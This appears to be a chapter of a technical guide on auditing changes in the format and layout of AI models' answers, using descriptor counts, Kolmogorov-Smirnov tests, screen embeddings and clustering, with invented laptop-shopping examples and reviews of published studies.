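The auditor measures the screen by opening each answer in an automated browser with a fixed window size. The browser can report every element's position, size and colours. A program uses these to compute each option's share of the area, its distance from the top of the page, and whether it is visible without scrolling. Web accessibility guidelines define contrast as (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the relative luminance of the lighter and darker colours. This ratio ranges from 1 for identical colours to 21 for black on white.

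If the laptop answer is 1,200 pixels tall and the window is 1,280 by 720, 60 per cent of the page shows without scrolling, and the warranty picker is out of sight. The first laptop's card takes up half the combined area of the three cards.

An auditor of a phone app may have only screenshots. *Screen Parsing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recovers the interface's structure from these with three models, one to detect the elements, one to predict their tree, and one to label groups such as toolbars. The system discards any detection with a confidence below 0.7, so if a new style made buttons harder to recognise, the button count could fall even though every button was still there. It would be wise to test the detector on screens whose code is available, with each screen shown in both the old style and the new.

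### Controls and options

For interaction, a program counts the buttons, sliders and text fields and reads their starting values. It should take these values from the running page, because scripts often set them as the page loads. An automated browser can also click through the interface and record the fewest clicks needed to reveal an option. If "No extra cover" were hidden behind a link labelled "More choices", the count would be 1 instead of 0. The number of possible click sequences grows quickly, so the auditor needs a limit, perhaps three clicks.

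How a page treats options is harder to extract, because the program first has to work out which parts of the page are alternatives to each other. In a structured message, the options are usually repeated components, like the three laptop cards, but in free code they may take any form. The program can then record their order, their relative sizes and the attributes the answer compares. Product names change with every request, so it is more useful to record ranks, such as whether the first laptop is the cheapest or the most expensive. The choice of attributes is partly format and partly information, since leaving out battery life changes both how the table looks and what the reader learns.

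### Changing one default

The table shows part of the descriptor vector for the laptop answer, before and after one change. The second version preselects a three-year warranty costing £90 instead of "No extra cover".

| Descriptor | Original | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | 1 | 1 |
| Bold phrases per 100 words | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| List items | 0 | 0 |
| Table columns | 4 | 4 |
| Emoji | 0 | 0 |
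| Nodes in the tree | 22 | 22 |
| Levels in the tree | 4 | 4 |
| First card's share of card area | 50% | 50% |
| Share of page visible without scrolling | 60% | 60% |
| Buttons | 1 | 1 |
| Price of the preselected warranty | £0 | £90 |
| Clicks to order without extra cover | 1 | 2 |
| Price rank of the first laptop | 1 (most expensive) | 1 (most expensive) |
| Attributes compared | 3 | 3 |

Only two of the fourteen rows change. On the screen, a dot moves from one small circle to another, which affects at most about 500 of 1.5 million pixels. The tree edit distance is 0 if the labels record only component types and 2 if they also record which warranty is selected. Even 2 is less than the distance for removing the pictures. An A2UI message keeps the components apart from the values they display, so a program that reads only the component tree could miss the change.

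Combining the rows into one distance would make the measurement worse, because the result would depend on whether the auditor recorded the warranty price in pounds or pence. Rescaling would fix that, but the twelve unchanged rows would dilute the change in the two that matter. Defaults and prices therefore need separate tests.

Agreement with human judgements of similarity is also an unreliable guide to which descriptors to keep, because someone comparing the two versions could easily call them identical and still pay £90 more with the second.

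### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Once every output has a value for a descriptor, the auditor can compare the values from two periods. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one descriptor at a time. For each value x, it takes the share of outputs at or below x in each sample. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares at any x.

In another invented example, an auditor counts how many options the assistant shows in 1,000 comparisons from September and 1,000 from October.

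| Options shown | September, this many or fewer | October, this many or fewer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 90% | 75% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average is four options in both months, so comparing averages would miss the change. But the assistant now shows two or six options much more often, and D is 0.15. For two samples of n independent outputs each, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance one time in twenty. With 1,000 outputs per month, this threshold is 0.061, so a D of 0.15 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

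The threshold assumes a descriptor that varies continuously. It is too strict for counts with many ties, so the test raises false alarms at less than its nominal rate but misses more real changes. For a yes-or-no descriptor, D is the difference between the shares of "yes" values in the two samples.

### You've Changed

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used this test to check whether the model behind a service has been replaced. They generated 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with each of five OpenAI models, from text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. For every text they computed twelve features, including the word count, the share of words longer than six letters, sentiment, reading ease, two measures of vocabulary diversity, and perplexity, which measures how poorly the model GPT-2 predicts the text.

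As a basic check, the researchers split each model's texts into two halves and compared their perplexity. The test found no significant difference between the halves for any of the five models. Between successive models, D for perplexity ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, far above the threshold. Word count and the share of long words, two of the simplest features, were among the most reliable. The count of common verbs did poorly at every sample size.

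A model may change while someone is still collecting texts from it, so Dima and colleagues also compared collections that mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count distinguished 97 per cent of pairs whose proportions differed by 3 percentage points and none of those that differed by 2. With 22,000 texts in each, it distinguished 84 per cent of pairs that differed by 2 points and none of those that differed by 1.

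Most of this limit follows from arithmetic. If two models differ by D on some feature, shifting a share δ of the texts from one to the other moves the mixture by δ × D. For perplexity, D between these two models was 0.365, so a shift of 5 percentage points should give about 0.018, and the observed values were 0.017 and 0.020. A shift of 1 percentage point should give about 0.004, well below the threshold of 0.013 for 22,000 texts. Detecting a shift that small would require roughly 280,000 texts in each sample.

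The mixture results may be less noisy than an auditor's would be. At the 1-point level, the observed D was only 0.003 to 0.004, but two independent samples of 22,000 texts from the same model would typically differ by about 0.008. The paired collections therefore probably shared most of their texts, which removes much of the sampling noise. An auditor who draws fresh outputs each month would see more noise and miss some changes just above the limit.

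In a final experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews under each of three sets of instructions. Adding a line that called the model the darkest and saddest ever, prefaced by a request to ignore it, lowered the average sentiment from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A line calling it the brightest and happiest also lowered sentiment, to 0.48. The test detected both changes but could not identify their causes, and guessing the cause from the direction of the change would have given the wrong answer for the second.

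The study sets a precedent for measuring format drift this way, but it does not test the method on format. None of the twelve features measures markup or layout, and four of the five OpenAI models had been retired by January 2024. Dima and colleagues also wrongly describe the p-value as the probability that the samples share a source, when it is the probability of a gap at least this large if they do.

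### Where a list of features fails

An auditor who counts a fixed list of features can detect changes only in those features. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) told twelve models to write plain prose without markdown. Headings, bullets and bold type fell to zero or nearly zero in all of them. But em dashes per 1,000 words fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 in GPT-4.1, compared with a fall from 9.1 to 0.2 in Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who counted only markup would have seen almost no difference between the two models. Auditors can find more features to count in published taxonomies. *ReFormBench* (2026), a benchmark for correcting the format of answers, includes parallel columns, appendices, dialogue turns and interface panels, some of which an auditor of shopping advice might not think of.

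Testing more descriptors produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent descriptors, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 1,000 outputs per period, this raises the threshold for D from 0.061 to 0.082. The correction made the test used by Dima and colleagues less sensitive. With 11,000 texts, the corrected test on all their features detected every difference of 4 points but none of 3 points, while word count alone had detected almost all the 3-point differences. They could not have known beforehand that word count would do best, so the correction still seems justified.

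Descriptors also overlap. If an assistant starts using bigger tables, the number of columns, the number of rows and the area covered by tables all rise, so one change is detected three times. The Bonferroni correction still works with overlapping descriptors, but it is stricter than it needs to be. Fisher's method combines the p-values of several tests into one and assumes the tests are independent, so it would count the same evidence three times. Dima and colleagues applied Fisher's method to word count, sentiment and vocabulary diversity, which they call "arguably independent", although they also note that diversity measures are sensitive to length.

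Screen descriptors can also change when the code does not, because the same code can look different on different devices. *vWitness* (2020), a system for certifying what users see on web pages, shows one site at two resolutions with different amounts of information visible. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) studied model-written pages that broke on some devices or browsers. Of these pages, 97.5 per cent contained code for adapting to the screen, but in 46 per cent the tag that sets the page's width on phones was missing or wrong, so a phone would lay the page out as if for a desktop and then shrink it. Version 1.0 of A2UI leaves visual styling entirely to the app, so a redesign of the app can change every screen descriptor. An auditor can hold the styling constant by rendering both the old and the new outputs with the same saved version of the browser and the app.

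Developers may also optimise for the listed features. If a regulator tracked the relative size of product cards, a company could keep the cards equal and put a "Best choice" badge on the one it wanted to sell. A similar shift can happen without any intent to evade. If raters favour answers with bold type and lists, and the company penalises both, training may produce answers that stand out in some other way. Keeping a few descriptors secret would help, but would also make the audit harder for others to check.

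### Attributes that a language model labels

A language model can label properties that are easy to recognise but hard to write a rule for, such as whether a paragraph steers the reader towards one laptop. Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen-3.8-27b short definitions of two conventions, a stock opening such as "Sure!" and a stock closing such as an offer of further help, and asked for a yes or no on each. A list restricted to markup would have left out both conventions, yet relative to the variation within each model, their labels separated the 18 models in the study more sharply than any of the other 23 measures.

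Labels from a model are less predictable than counts. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Kombai, compared several ways of scoring how alike two interface designs are. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human reviewers. But when the researchers altered designs by increasing amounts, the similarity score from the best judge, Grok 4.6, did not always fall. They chose a method based on learned embeddings for their leaderboard instead. Answers to a narrow yes-or-no question are probably more stable than an overall score, but an auditor should run the same test on them.

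Expert rules are repeatable and open to inspection, but they reflect the experts' purposes. Rusia and colleagues list changes that leave a design materially the same, including new text, different icons, a larger font and, within limits, different spacing. Ignoring these changes is reasonable in a study of creativity, but in a study of how people choose between mortgages, font size could be the most important thing on the screen.

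A program is better for counting defaults, order, size and price, because its counts are exact and anyone can repeat them on the stored outputs. A model can label the remaining features, but its version has to stay fixed, since a change in the labeller can look like drift. People also need to check a sample of the labels by hand. A model can also help extend the list of features. The auditor can show it outputs from two dates, ask what differs, and write a rule for any difference that keeps coming up. The new rule then needs a test on outputs the model has not seen.

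## Using embeddings to compare whole layouts

An embedding covers the whole output at once, unlike a list of descriptors. A trained model called the encoder, which serves as the rule φ, turns each output into a vector of several hundred numbers. Similar outputs should get vectors that lie close together. The individual numbers have no names, so an auditor can see that two layouts differ but can't directly see how. Which outputs count as similar depends on the encoder's training, and few developers have trained one to compare formats.

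### Three kinds of encoder

The simplest method is to feed the text, markdown or page code to a text encoder. This keeps the wording and markup symbols but loses anything that appears only when a browser draws the page, such as the relative size of two cards. Developers usually train these encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together, but the vectors also capture other attributes. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) show that, for summaries of Swiss court cases, the direction of greatest variation in the vectors separated German from French almost exactly.

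Page length is a practical problem. Multilingual E5-small, a common text encoder, reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and the first 512 tokens of a generated web page may be almost all style rules. The auditor can embed a long page in pieces and average the vectors, but the average stays the same if the pieces are reordered.

Image encoders work from a screenshot. Two common ones are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures alone. They capture colour, size and position, but not what the screenshot leaves out, such as closed menus and animation. They can also lose small details. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks the shorter side of an image to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. The laptop answer, at 1,280 by 1,200 pixels, would shrink more than fivefold, leaving a 16-pixel dot that marks the preselected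 warranty about 3 pixels wide. On a phone page several screens long, the crop would remove the top of the page, including the first option. Embedding one screenful at a time avoids this.

The third kind of encoder takes a list, tree or graph of the components, with their types and positions. It keeps the arrangement and usually loses colours and pictures. If a detector extracts the components from a screenshot, its mistakes carry over into the embedding. Ayli, Jalloul and colleagues (2025) estimate a detection error of 5 to 8 per cent in *UISearch*, a search system for screens of financial software.

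### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of vector a. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Here is an invented example with three numbers per vector. Real encoders do not have such tidy coordinates.

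| Answer | Laptops | Mortgages | Table (+) or prose (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops in a table | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Laptops in prose | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Mortgages in a table | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Every vector has length √5. The two laptop answers have a similarity of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 and the two tables 1/5 = 0.2, so the laptop table's nearest neighbour is the laptop prose. If the encoder halved the subject's weight from 2 to 1, the similarity would be 0 for the laptop answers and 0.5 for the tables, and the laptop table's nearest neighbour would be the other table.

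The absolute size of a cosine means little. Suppose the encoder adds a fourth number, 5, to all three vectors because they all represent screenshots of web pages. With the original weights, the similarities become 28/30 = 0.93 and 26/30 = 0.87. They are now almost equal, but their order has not changed.

Ayli and colleagues compared all pairs of about 20,000 screens. The average similarity was 0.94 for the basic CLIP model and 0.89 for DINOv2, with standard deviations of 0.041 and 0.067. For their own encoder, which works from a graph of components, the average was 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.11. They say that the image encoders show "representation collapse" and that their own encoder has 2.7 times the spread of the best vision model, but their figures give 2.7 times the spread of basic CLIP and 1.6 times that of DINOv2. A wide spread also doesn't show that an encoder is accurate,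 since random vectors can be widely spread too. Much of the apparent collapse could come from a component that the vectors share, like the 5 in the example.

An auditor can remove most of a shared component by subtracting the average vector of the reference sample from every vector. The average has to be the same for both periods, because subtracting October's own average from the October vectors would erase any drift in the average.

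### Encoders built for interfaces

In *Screen2Vec*, Li, Popowski and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on 66,261 Android screens by having it predict a screen from those that users visited before and after. The encoder combined the text and type of each component with a separate layout vector of 64 numbers. To obtain the layout vector, they drew each screen as coloured boxes, one colour for text and another for everything else, and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the drawings. The app store description dominated the embedding when they included it in training, so they attached it afterwards. The description makes up half of the final vector and is identical for every screen in an app. For a format monitor, the 64 layout numbers would be the most useful part.

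The other system is Screen Parsing, which recovers an interface's structure from a screenshot. Wu and colleagues took a vector from inside its structure-predicting model and found it "largely invariant" to changes in language, colour theme, display scaling and small pieces of content. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of sample screens, with no score. The result is plausible because the model receives only the type and position of each element, not the words or colours. The vector could still change if a translation made the buttons longer.

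*Fusing UI Structure & Semantics for Feature-Oriented App Screen Retrieval & Clustering* (Vajjala, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes FRAME, a more recent system for comparing screens that builds on CLIP. FRAME converts the screenshot to greyscale, doubles the contrast and detects the components. Each component gets an image vector from CLIP and a text vector from the language model BERT. FRAME then mixes in the vectors of components within 300 pixels, weights groups of components by a geometric measure of their size, and adds a CLIP vector of the whole screen.

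The test was to retrieve screens with the same function, such as shopping carts, from three collections of Android screens. The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first result with the right label is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on.

| Collection | Screens | Labels | Screen2Vec | BERT (text only) | CLIP | FRAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1,370 | 21 | 0.485 | 0.436 | 0.596 | 0.673 |
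| Avgust | 2,475 | 25 | 0.512 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| Enrico | 1,460 | 20 | 0.427 | 0.385 | 0.505 | 0.539 |

FRAME scored highest on all three, although its lead over CLIP on Enrico was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). But the labels describe what a screen is for, and on Avgust a text-only encoder did as well as CLIP. FRAME's advantage also comes partly from words. On Aurora, CLIP's score rose to 0.645 when only the component text was added and to 0.608 when only the component images were added. On Avgust, the images helped slightly more than the text.

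The gap in clustering was much larger. On Avgust, the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random groups and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.003 for CLIP and 0.318 for FRAME. CLIP returned a correct screen first 85 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with clustering no better than chance, so the retrieval scores deserve more weight.

CLIP rated a splash screen, a search screen and a password screen as very similar, apparently because they had the same colours. FRAME did worse than CLIP on sign-in and sign-up screens, which often have nearly identical fields and differ mainly in their text. That is a failure for someone searching by function, but an encoder for format should put those screens close together.

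### The distance between two sets of screens

Cosine similarity compares two outputs, but measuring drift requires comparing two collections. In *RAP*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) had several systems turn the same 150 scientific papers into conference posters, and compared the results with more than 25,000 posters made by people. They used a Fréchet distance to measure how human-like the posters were as a group. They measured variety by the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the DINOv2 vectors of a system's posters.

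This distance summarises each set of vectors by its average, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The standard formula is

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the power ½ denotes a matrix square root. Published scores are usually d² itself. With only one number per output, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

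In the earlier example of options per comparison, the average was four in both months, but the standard deviation rose from 1.10 in September to 1.52 in October. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.42², so d² is about 0.18. The measure detects this change, but it can't detect one that leaves both the average and the standard deviation unchanged. For example, an assistant might show three options in half of its comparisons and five in the other half. If it switches to showing four options three quarters of the time, and two and six an eighth of the time each, the average is still 4, the standard deviation is still 1, and the distance is 0.

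The choice of encoder can also reverse a ranking. He and colleagues measured the distance between generated and human posters with both Inception, an older image classifier, and DINOv2. The image generator Nano Banana Pro came closer to the human posters than a system called P2P when they used Inception (24 against 33), but P2P came closer when they used DINOv2 (377 against 484). An auditor could find more drift in March than in April with one encoder and the reverse with another.

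There is some evidence that the DINOv2 version responds to layout. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model rebuilt existing posters as web pages. The pages' distance to the originals fell from 977 to 93 when the model received the detected position of every block. That step also pasted the original figures into the pages, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

Small samples inflate the distance. DINOv2 vectors have between 384 and 1,536 numbers, depending on the version, and 150 outputs are too few to estimate a covariance matrix that large reliably. The auditor can estimate the inflation by splitting the reference sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves, if the later comparison uses samples the same size as those halves. Kernel two-sample tests make fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

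### Content leakage

All of these measures assume that the distance between embeddings reflects format. If it also reflects subject matter, a rise in questions about mortgages will look like a change in layout. This content leakage is the main difficulty with embeddings, and an auditor should measure it before using an encoder.

To test whether an encoder captures format rather than subject, the auditor can take ten subjects, such as laptops, mortgages and pasta recipes, and present each in ten formats, such as a table, a row of cards and plain paragraphs, keeping the facts about each subject the same. The auditor then embeds all 100 pages and finds each page's nearest neighbour. Of the other 99 pages, 9 share its format, 9 share its subject and 81 share neither, so if the embeddings reflected neither format nor subject, the nearest neighbour would match on each about 9 per cent of the time.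 The score is the share of pages whose nearest neighbour has the same format. It should be close to 100 per cent for an encoder that captures format, and a high share of subject matches indicates that subject is leaking into the embeddings.

Templates filled from one data file per subject keep the facts identical, but the pages are tidier than an assistant's real output, so the test would be worth repeating on real answers that people have sorted by format. The test also needs a harder version in which the formats differ only in details, such as which option comes first or how wide its card is. An encoder that easily distinguishes tables from paragraphs could still miss these differences.

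The closest published results are for writing style. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared encoders on two tasks. In the first, the encoder matches sentences by style, with no competition from content. In the second, it must choose between a sentence with the same style and one with the same content, so guessing would score 0.50. The general language model roberta-base scored 0.90 on the first task and 0.05 on the second. For emoji, which a simple program could count, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The model could recognise style, but content nearly always affected the distance between embeddings more.

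Image encoders have a similar bias. *RB-Modulation* (2024), a study of image generation, tested scores based on CLIP and on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. It reports that images with more of the reference picture's subject matter consistently scored higher. For example, when the reference was in an isometric drawing style, an image with a lighthouse scored higher on both than images that were closer to the reference in style.

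Leakage matters most with live traffic. A prompt panel covers the same subjects at both dates, so most of their effect cancels out. Some leakage remains because the assistant may recommend different laptops in October, with different names and photographs. Content also varies from run to run, and this noise makes a small change in format harder to detect.

### Reducing the leakage

The most direct way to keep content from affecting the comparison is to remove it before embedding. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, did this for maths problems and comments on essays. They had a language model find names, numbers and quotations, replaced these with tags showing their type, and checked the results with programs and by hand.

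Before masking, maths problems from the six models were 41–112 per cent more similar to each other than those written by people. Masking reduced this gap to 17–60 per cent, but for essay comments it widened the gap from 27–50 per cent to 48–59 per cent. Masking also makes texts more alike because it gives them the same tags. Among the maths problems written by people, average similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.48. An auditor should therefore compare masked outputs only with other masked outputs.

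On a web page, a script could replace every letter with "x", every digit with "0" and every picture with a grey box of the same size before taking the screenshot. Letters differ in width, so the script would first have to fix the size of each element, or the lines would break in new places. The coloured boxes that Li and colleagues used also hide the fonts.

Masking loses the emphasis that comes from wording. Badges reading "best choice" and "last season" both become "xxxx xxxxxx", although the first encourages people to buy the laptop and the second may put them off. Grey boxes hide the difference between a flattering photograph and a dull one. If the assistant draws its charts as pictures, the boxes also hide a switch from bar charts to pie charts. Some of the subject remains visible after masking, because a recipe with twelve steps still looks like a recipe.

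It makes sense to embed every output twice, with and without the mask. If only the unmasked vectors move, the wording, pictures or subject matter has changed, and the auditor can examine those with labelled attributes.

### Regressing out the topic

Another remedy leaves the output alone and corrects the vectors. Fan and colleagues used a method called LEACE, which finds the matrix P that changes the vectors X as little as possible while removing every linear trace of a known label C:

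minimise E|PX − X|² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0.

If C records the topic, the correction gives every topic the same average vector. Fan and colleagues removed the source or language of documents so that distance would reflect their topic. In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose counterpart came up first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. A format monitor would instead remove the topic, which they did not test.

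As they warn, the correction can also distort whatever is correlated with the label. Suppose the assistant normally shows laptops in tables and recipes in lists. The difference between the average laptop answer and the average recipe answer is then partly a difference in format, and P removes that along with the difference in subject. If the assistant later starts putting recipes in tables, the vectors move in a direction that P has erased, and the monitor may miss the change. Fitting P on the crossed set of 100 pages largely avoids this problem, because that set shows every subject in every format.

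The correction is also only linear. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found that a nonlinear classifier could often still recover the erased attribute even when a linear one did little better than guessing. They also tried erasure without labels, for instance by removing the direction in which the vectors vary most. This improved search in their collections, but it would be risky for a format monitor because that direction might encode the format.

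Removing more of the unwanted attribute did not always make the vectors more useful. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, a linear classifier trained to identify the source still scored 0.70 after erasure without labels and 0.62 after erasure with labels, where 0.5 is guessing. The share of searches that found a matching summary in the top ten was almost the same, at 0.79 and 0.80. For a format monitor, the auditor should therefore repeat the nearest-neighbour test after the correction, as well as checking that the topic is harder to predict.

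### Training an encoder to ignore content

Contrastive training builds the distinction into the encoder. Each training example has three parts: an anchor, a positive that shares its format but not its subject, and a negative that shares its subject but not its format. For layouts, these might be laptops in a table, mortgages in a table and laptops on cards. The loss for one example is

max(0, |f(a) − f(p)|² − |f(a) − f(n)|² + α),

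where f is the encoder and α is a margin. It reaches zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin.

Patel and colleagues trained encoders of writing style in this way. They had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active voice or the use of emoji, and combined the pairs into about 320,000 triplets. On the task where matching by content and matching by style give different answers, their best encoder scored 0.31, far above the 0.05 of roberta-base, but it still matched by content more than two thirds of the time.

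The training also generalised poorly to features it had not covered. Training on only 34 of the 40 features lowered the average score from 0.31 to 0.22 and the score for contractions from 0.22 to zero. A layout encoder trained on tables, cards and paragraphs could similarly miss a change in the use of sliders. Layouts may be easier to encode than style because an auditor can generate exact examples from templates, but they would still need to test the encoder on subjects and formats left out of its training.

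An encoder also learns whatever kind of similarity its training rewards. Ayli and colleagues defined the similarity of screens with a formula that combines the types of component, their number, how densely they connect and the share that are interactive. None of these depends on the order of the options, so the contrastive part of the training doesn't reward the encoder for representing which laptop comes first.

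### Why the encoder has to stay fixed

All the vectors in a comparison have to come from the same frozen encoder. When developers retrain an encoder, the new coordinates may not correspond to the old ones, even if both versions are equally good, so the cosine between a September vector from the old version and an October vector from the new one is meaningless. Auditors who run an open-weight encoder on their own machine control when it changes. They would not have that control over OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which Tan and colleagues used, because outsiders can't download it.

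The rest of the pipeline around the encoder has to stay fixed as well, including the browser, the cropping, the masking script, the average the auditor subtracts and any matrix such as P. FRAME, for example, reduces its vectors from 1,792 numbers to 116. Vajjala and colleagues fitted that reduction on their training screens and apply it unchanged to new ones.

The drawback of freezing the encoder is that the monitor can't detect differences the encoder doesn't capture. If two layouts get the same vector, no method of grouping or testing the vectors can tell the layouts apart. FRAME's component detector ignores anything smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, which would probably include the small circles that show which warranty the assistant has preselected. UISearch's detector recognises 15 types of element, but not sliders, cards or charts, so it would miss these or mislabel them.

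Auditors can edit stored outputs to check which layout changes the embedding misses. They can make one change at a time, such as swapping two options, widening the first card or preselecting the paid warranty, and measure how far the vector moves. They can then compare that distance with the distance between repeated answers to the same prompt. If an edit moves the vector much less than ordinary variation does, the monitor would need a very large sample to detect that change, and a descriptor would work better.

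## Grouping outputs into provisional format types

Clustering groups outputs with similar vectors, whether the vectors are lists of descriptors or embeddings. The groups can stand in for the menu of formats that a generative interface lacks. If one group holds card layouts, another tables and a third plain paragraphs, an auditor can count the answers in each, as with the four templates. The types are provisional because a different algorithm, setting or sample could produce different ones.

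Anthropic already groups conversations with its assistant Claude by task. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 19,476 synthetic conversations, and the groups matched the known topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that come from too few users, so a version that groups formats could miss rare ones. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) is closer to a format monitor because it sorted screenshots of 73 homepages that people had built with AI into visual "archetypes".

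### K-means

K-means divides the outputs into K groups, where the auditor chooses K. It tries to minimise the average squared distance between each output and the centre of its group:

Q = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ |xᵢ − cₖ|²,

where n is the number of outputs, xᵢ is the vector of output i and cₖ is the centre of group k. The usual algorithm, which *Breathing K-Means* (2020) attributes to Lloyd, starts from K centres, often outputs picked at random. It then repeats two steps. In the assignment step, each output joins the group with the nearest centre. In the update step, each centre moves to the average of its group. The algorithm stops when the centres no longer move.

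In an invented example, six answers are grouped by the percentage of the page that tables and cards take up. The values are 0, 5, 10, 40, 50 and 60. K is 2, and the starting centres are 0 and 5.

| Round | Centres | Groups after assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 5 | {0} and {5, 10, 40, 50, 60} |
| 2 | 0 and 33 | {0, 5, 10} and {40, 50, 60} |
| 3 | 5 and 50 | {0, 5, 10} and {40, 50, 60} |

The poor starting centres did no harm here, but they often do. Von Luxburg (2009) shows in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* that when the data contain well-separated groups, the result depends mainly on how many starting centres fall in each group. If two centres start among the tables and none among the cards, k-means may split the tables and group the cards with another format. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the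 result with the lowest Q.

Q values can be compared only between clusterings of the same vectors with the same K. Squared distances depend on the scale of each encoder's vectors, so the total squared distances reported for the Enrico screens, 9,832 for CLIP and 68,605 for FRAME, can't show which encoder's groups were tighter. Vajjala and colleagues, who clustered the screens, took these totals to mean that CLIP's groups were tighter but less accurate.

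K-means works best when the groups are round and about equally wide, and it can miss rare formats. Suppose 900 paragraph answers are spread evenly along a line, and 20 calculators sit together at a point further along it. With K = 2, separating the paragraphs from the calculators gives the lowest Q only if the calculators are at least about two line-lengths from the middle of the paragraphs. If they are closer, k-means gets a lower Q by cutting the paragraphs in half and adding the calculators to the nearer half.

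### HDBSCAN

*Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) distinguishes partitioning, which puts every item in a group, from clustering, which may leave some items out. K-means is a partitioning method. HDBSCAN, the density-based method the paper describes, finds crowded regions separated by emptier ones and can leave the outputs in between unassigned.

Suppose a seventh answer arrives in which a table fills the whole page, with a value of 100. K-means has to put it with 40, 50 and 60, which drags that group's centre from 50 to 62.5, beyond all three of its original members. HDBSCAN handles the seven answers as follows:

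1. It finds each answer's core distance, the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. With k = 2, this is 5 for the answer at 5, which has close neighbours on both sides, and 50 for the answer at 100.
2. It replaces the distance between two answers with their mutual reachability distance, which is the largest of the distance itself and the two core distances. This pushes isolated answers further away. The distance from 60 to 100 rises from 40 to 50.
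3. It links all answers within some distance ε of each other and lowers ε gradually. Below 50, the answer at 100 drops out. Below 30, the rest split into {0, 5, 10} and {40, 50, 60}. The second group breaks up below 20 and the first below 10.
4. It ignores any fragment smaller than a minimum size, which the auditor sets. Here the minimum is 3, so the answer at 100 does not count as a group.
5. It scores each group by how long it lasts as the density, 1/ε, increases. Every member adds the density at which it drops out minus the density at which the group formed. The group {0, 5, 10} scores 3 × (1/10 − 1/30) = 0.20, and {40, 50, 60} scores 0.05.
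6. It picks the non-overlapping groups with the highest total score. The two groups total 0.25, while a single group of all seven scores 0.22, so HDBSCAN returns two groups and leaves the answer at 100 unassigned.

With HDBSCAN, the auditor doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and a group can have any shape. But the method relies on few outputs lying between the types. If the assistant starts making hybrids of cards and tables, they fill the gap between those types, and HDBSCAN may merge the two even if most answers are still plainly one or the other. Gaps are also hard to find in vectors with hundreds of numbers, so analysts often compress the vectors first. *One Tool, One Taste?* used UMAP, which is designed to keep similar screens together but can distort the distances between groups.

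### Freezing the types

The simplest way to monitor drift is to fit the types once, on the reference sample, and assign every later output to one of them. With k-means, each new output goes to the type with the nearest centre. Because the types stay the same from month to month, their shares can be compared using total variation distance, the population stability index and chi-square, as with the fixed menu.

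Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, detect drift by adjusting k-means groups to hold similar numbers of items, then comparing the counts in later data with a chi-square test. They cite a rule that, for the test to be accurate, each group should have an observed count above 50 and an expected count above 5, which would allow fewer than 20 types in a sample of 1,000 answers. They also warn that badly placed groups can hide drift. For example, if one type covers answers with three to five cards, its share stays the same when the assistant goes from mostly three cards to mostly five.

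If the types are frozen, the monitor also has to assign new formats to old categories. Suppose 30 per cent of answers use cards in September, and by October the assistant has switched 8 per cent of its answers from paragraphs to calculators with sliders. If the calculators lie closest to the centre of the card type, the monitor reports that cards have risen to 38 per cent. It measures the total drift correctly but misidentifies the calculators as cards.

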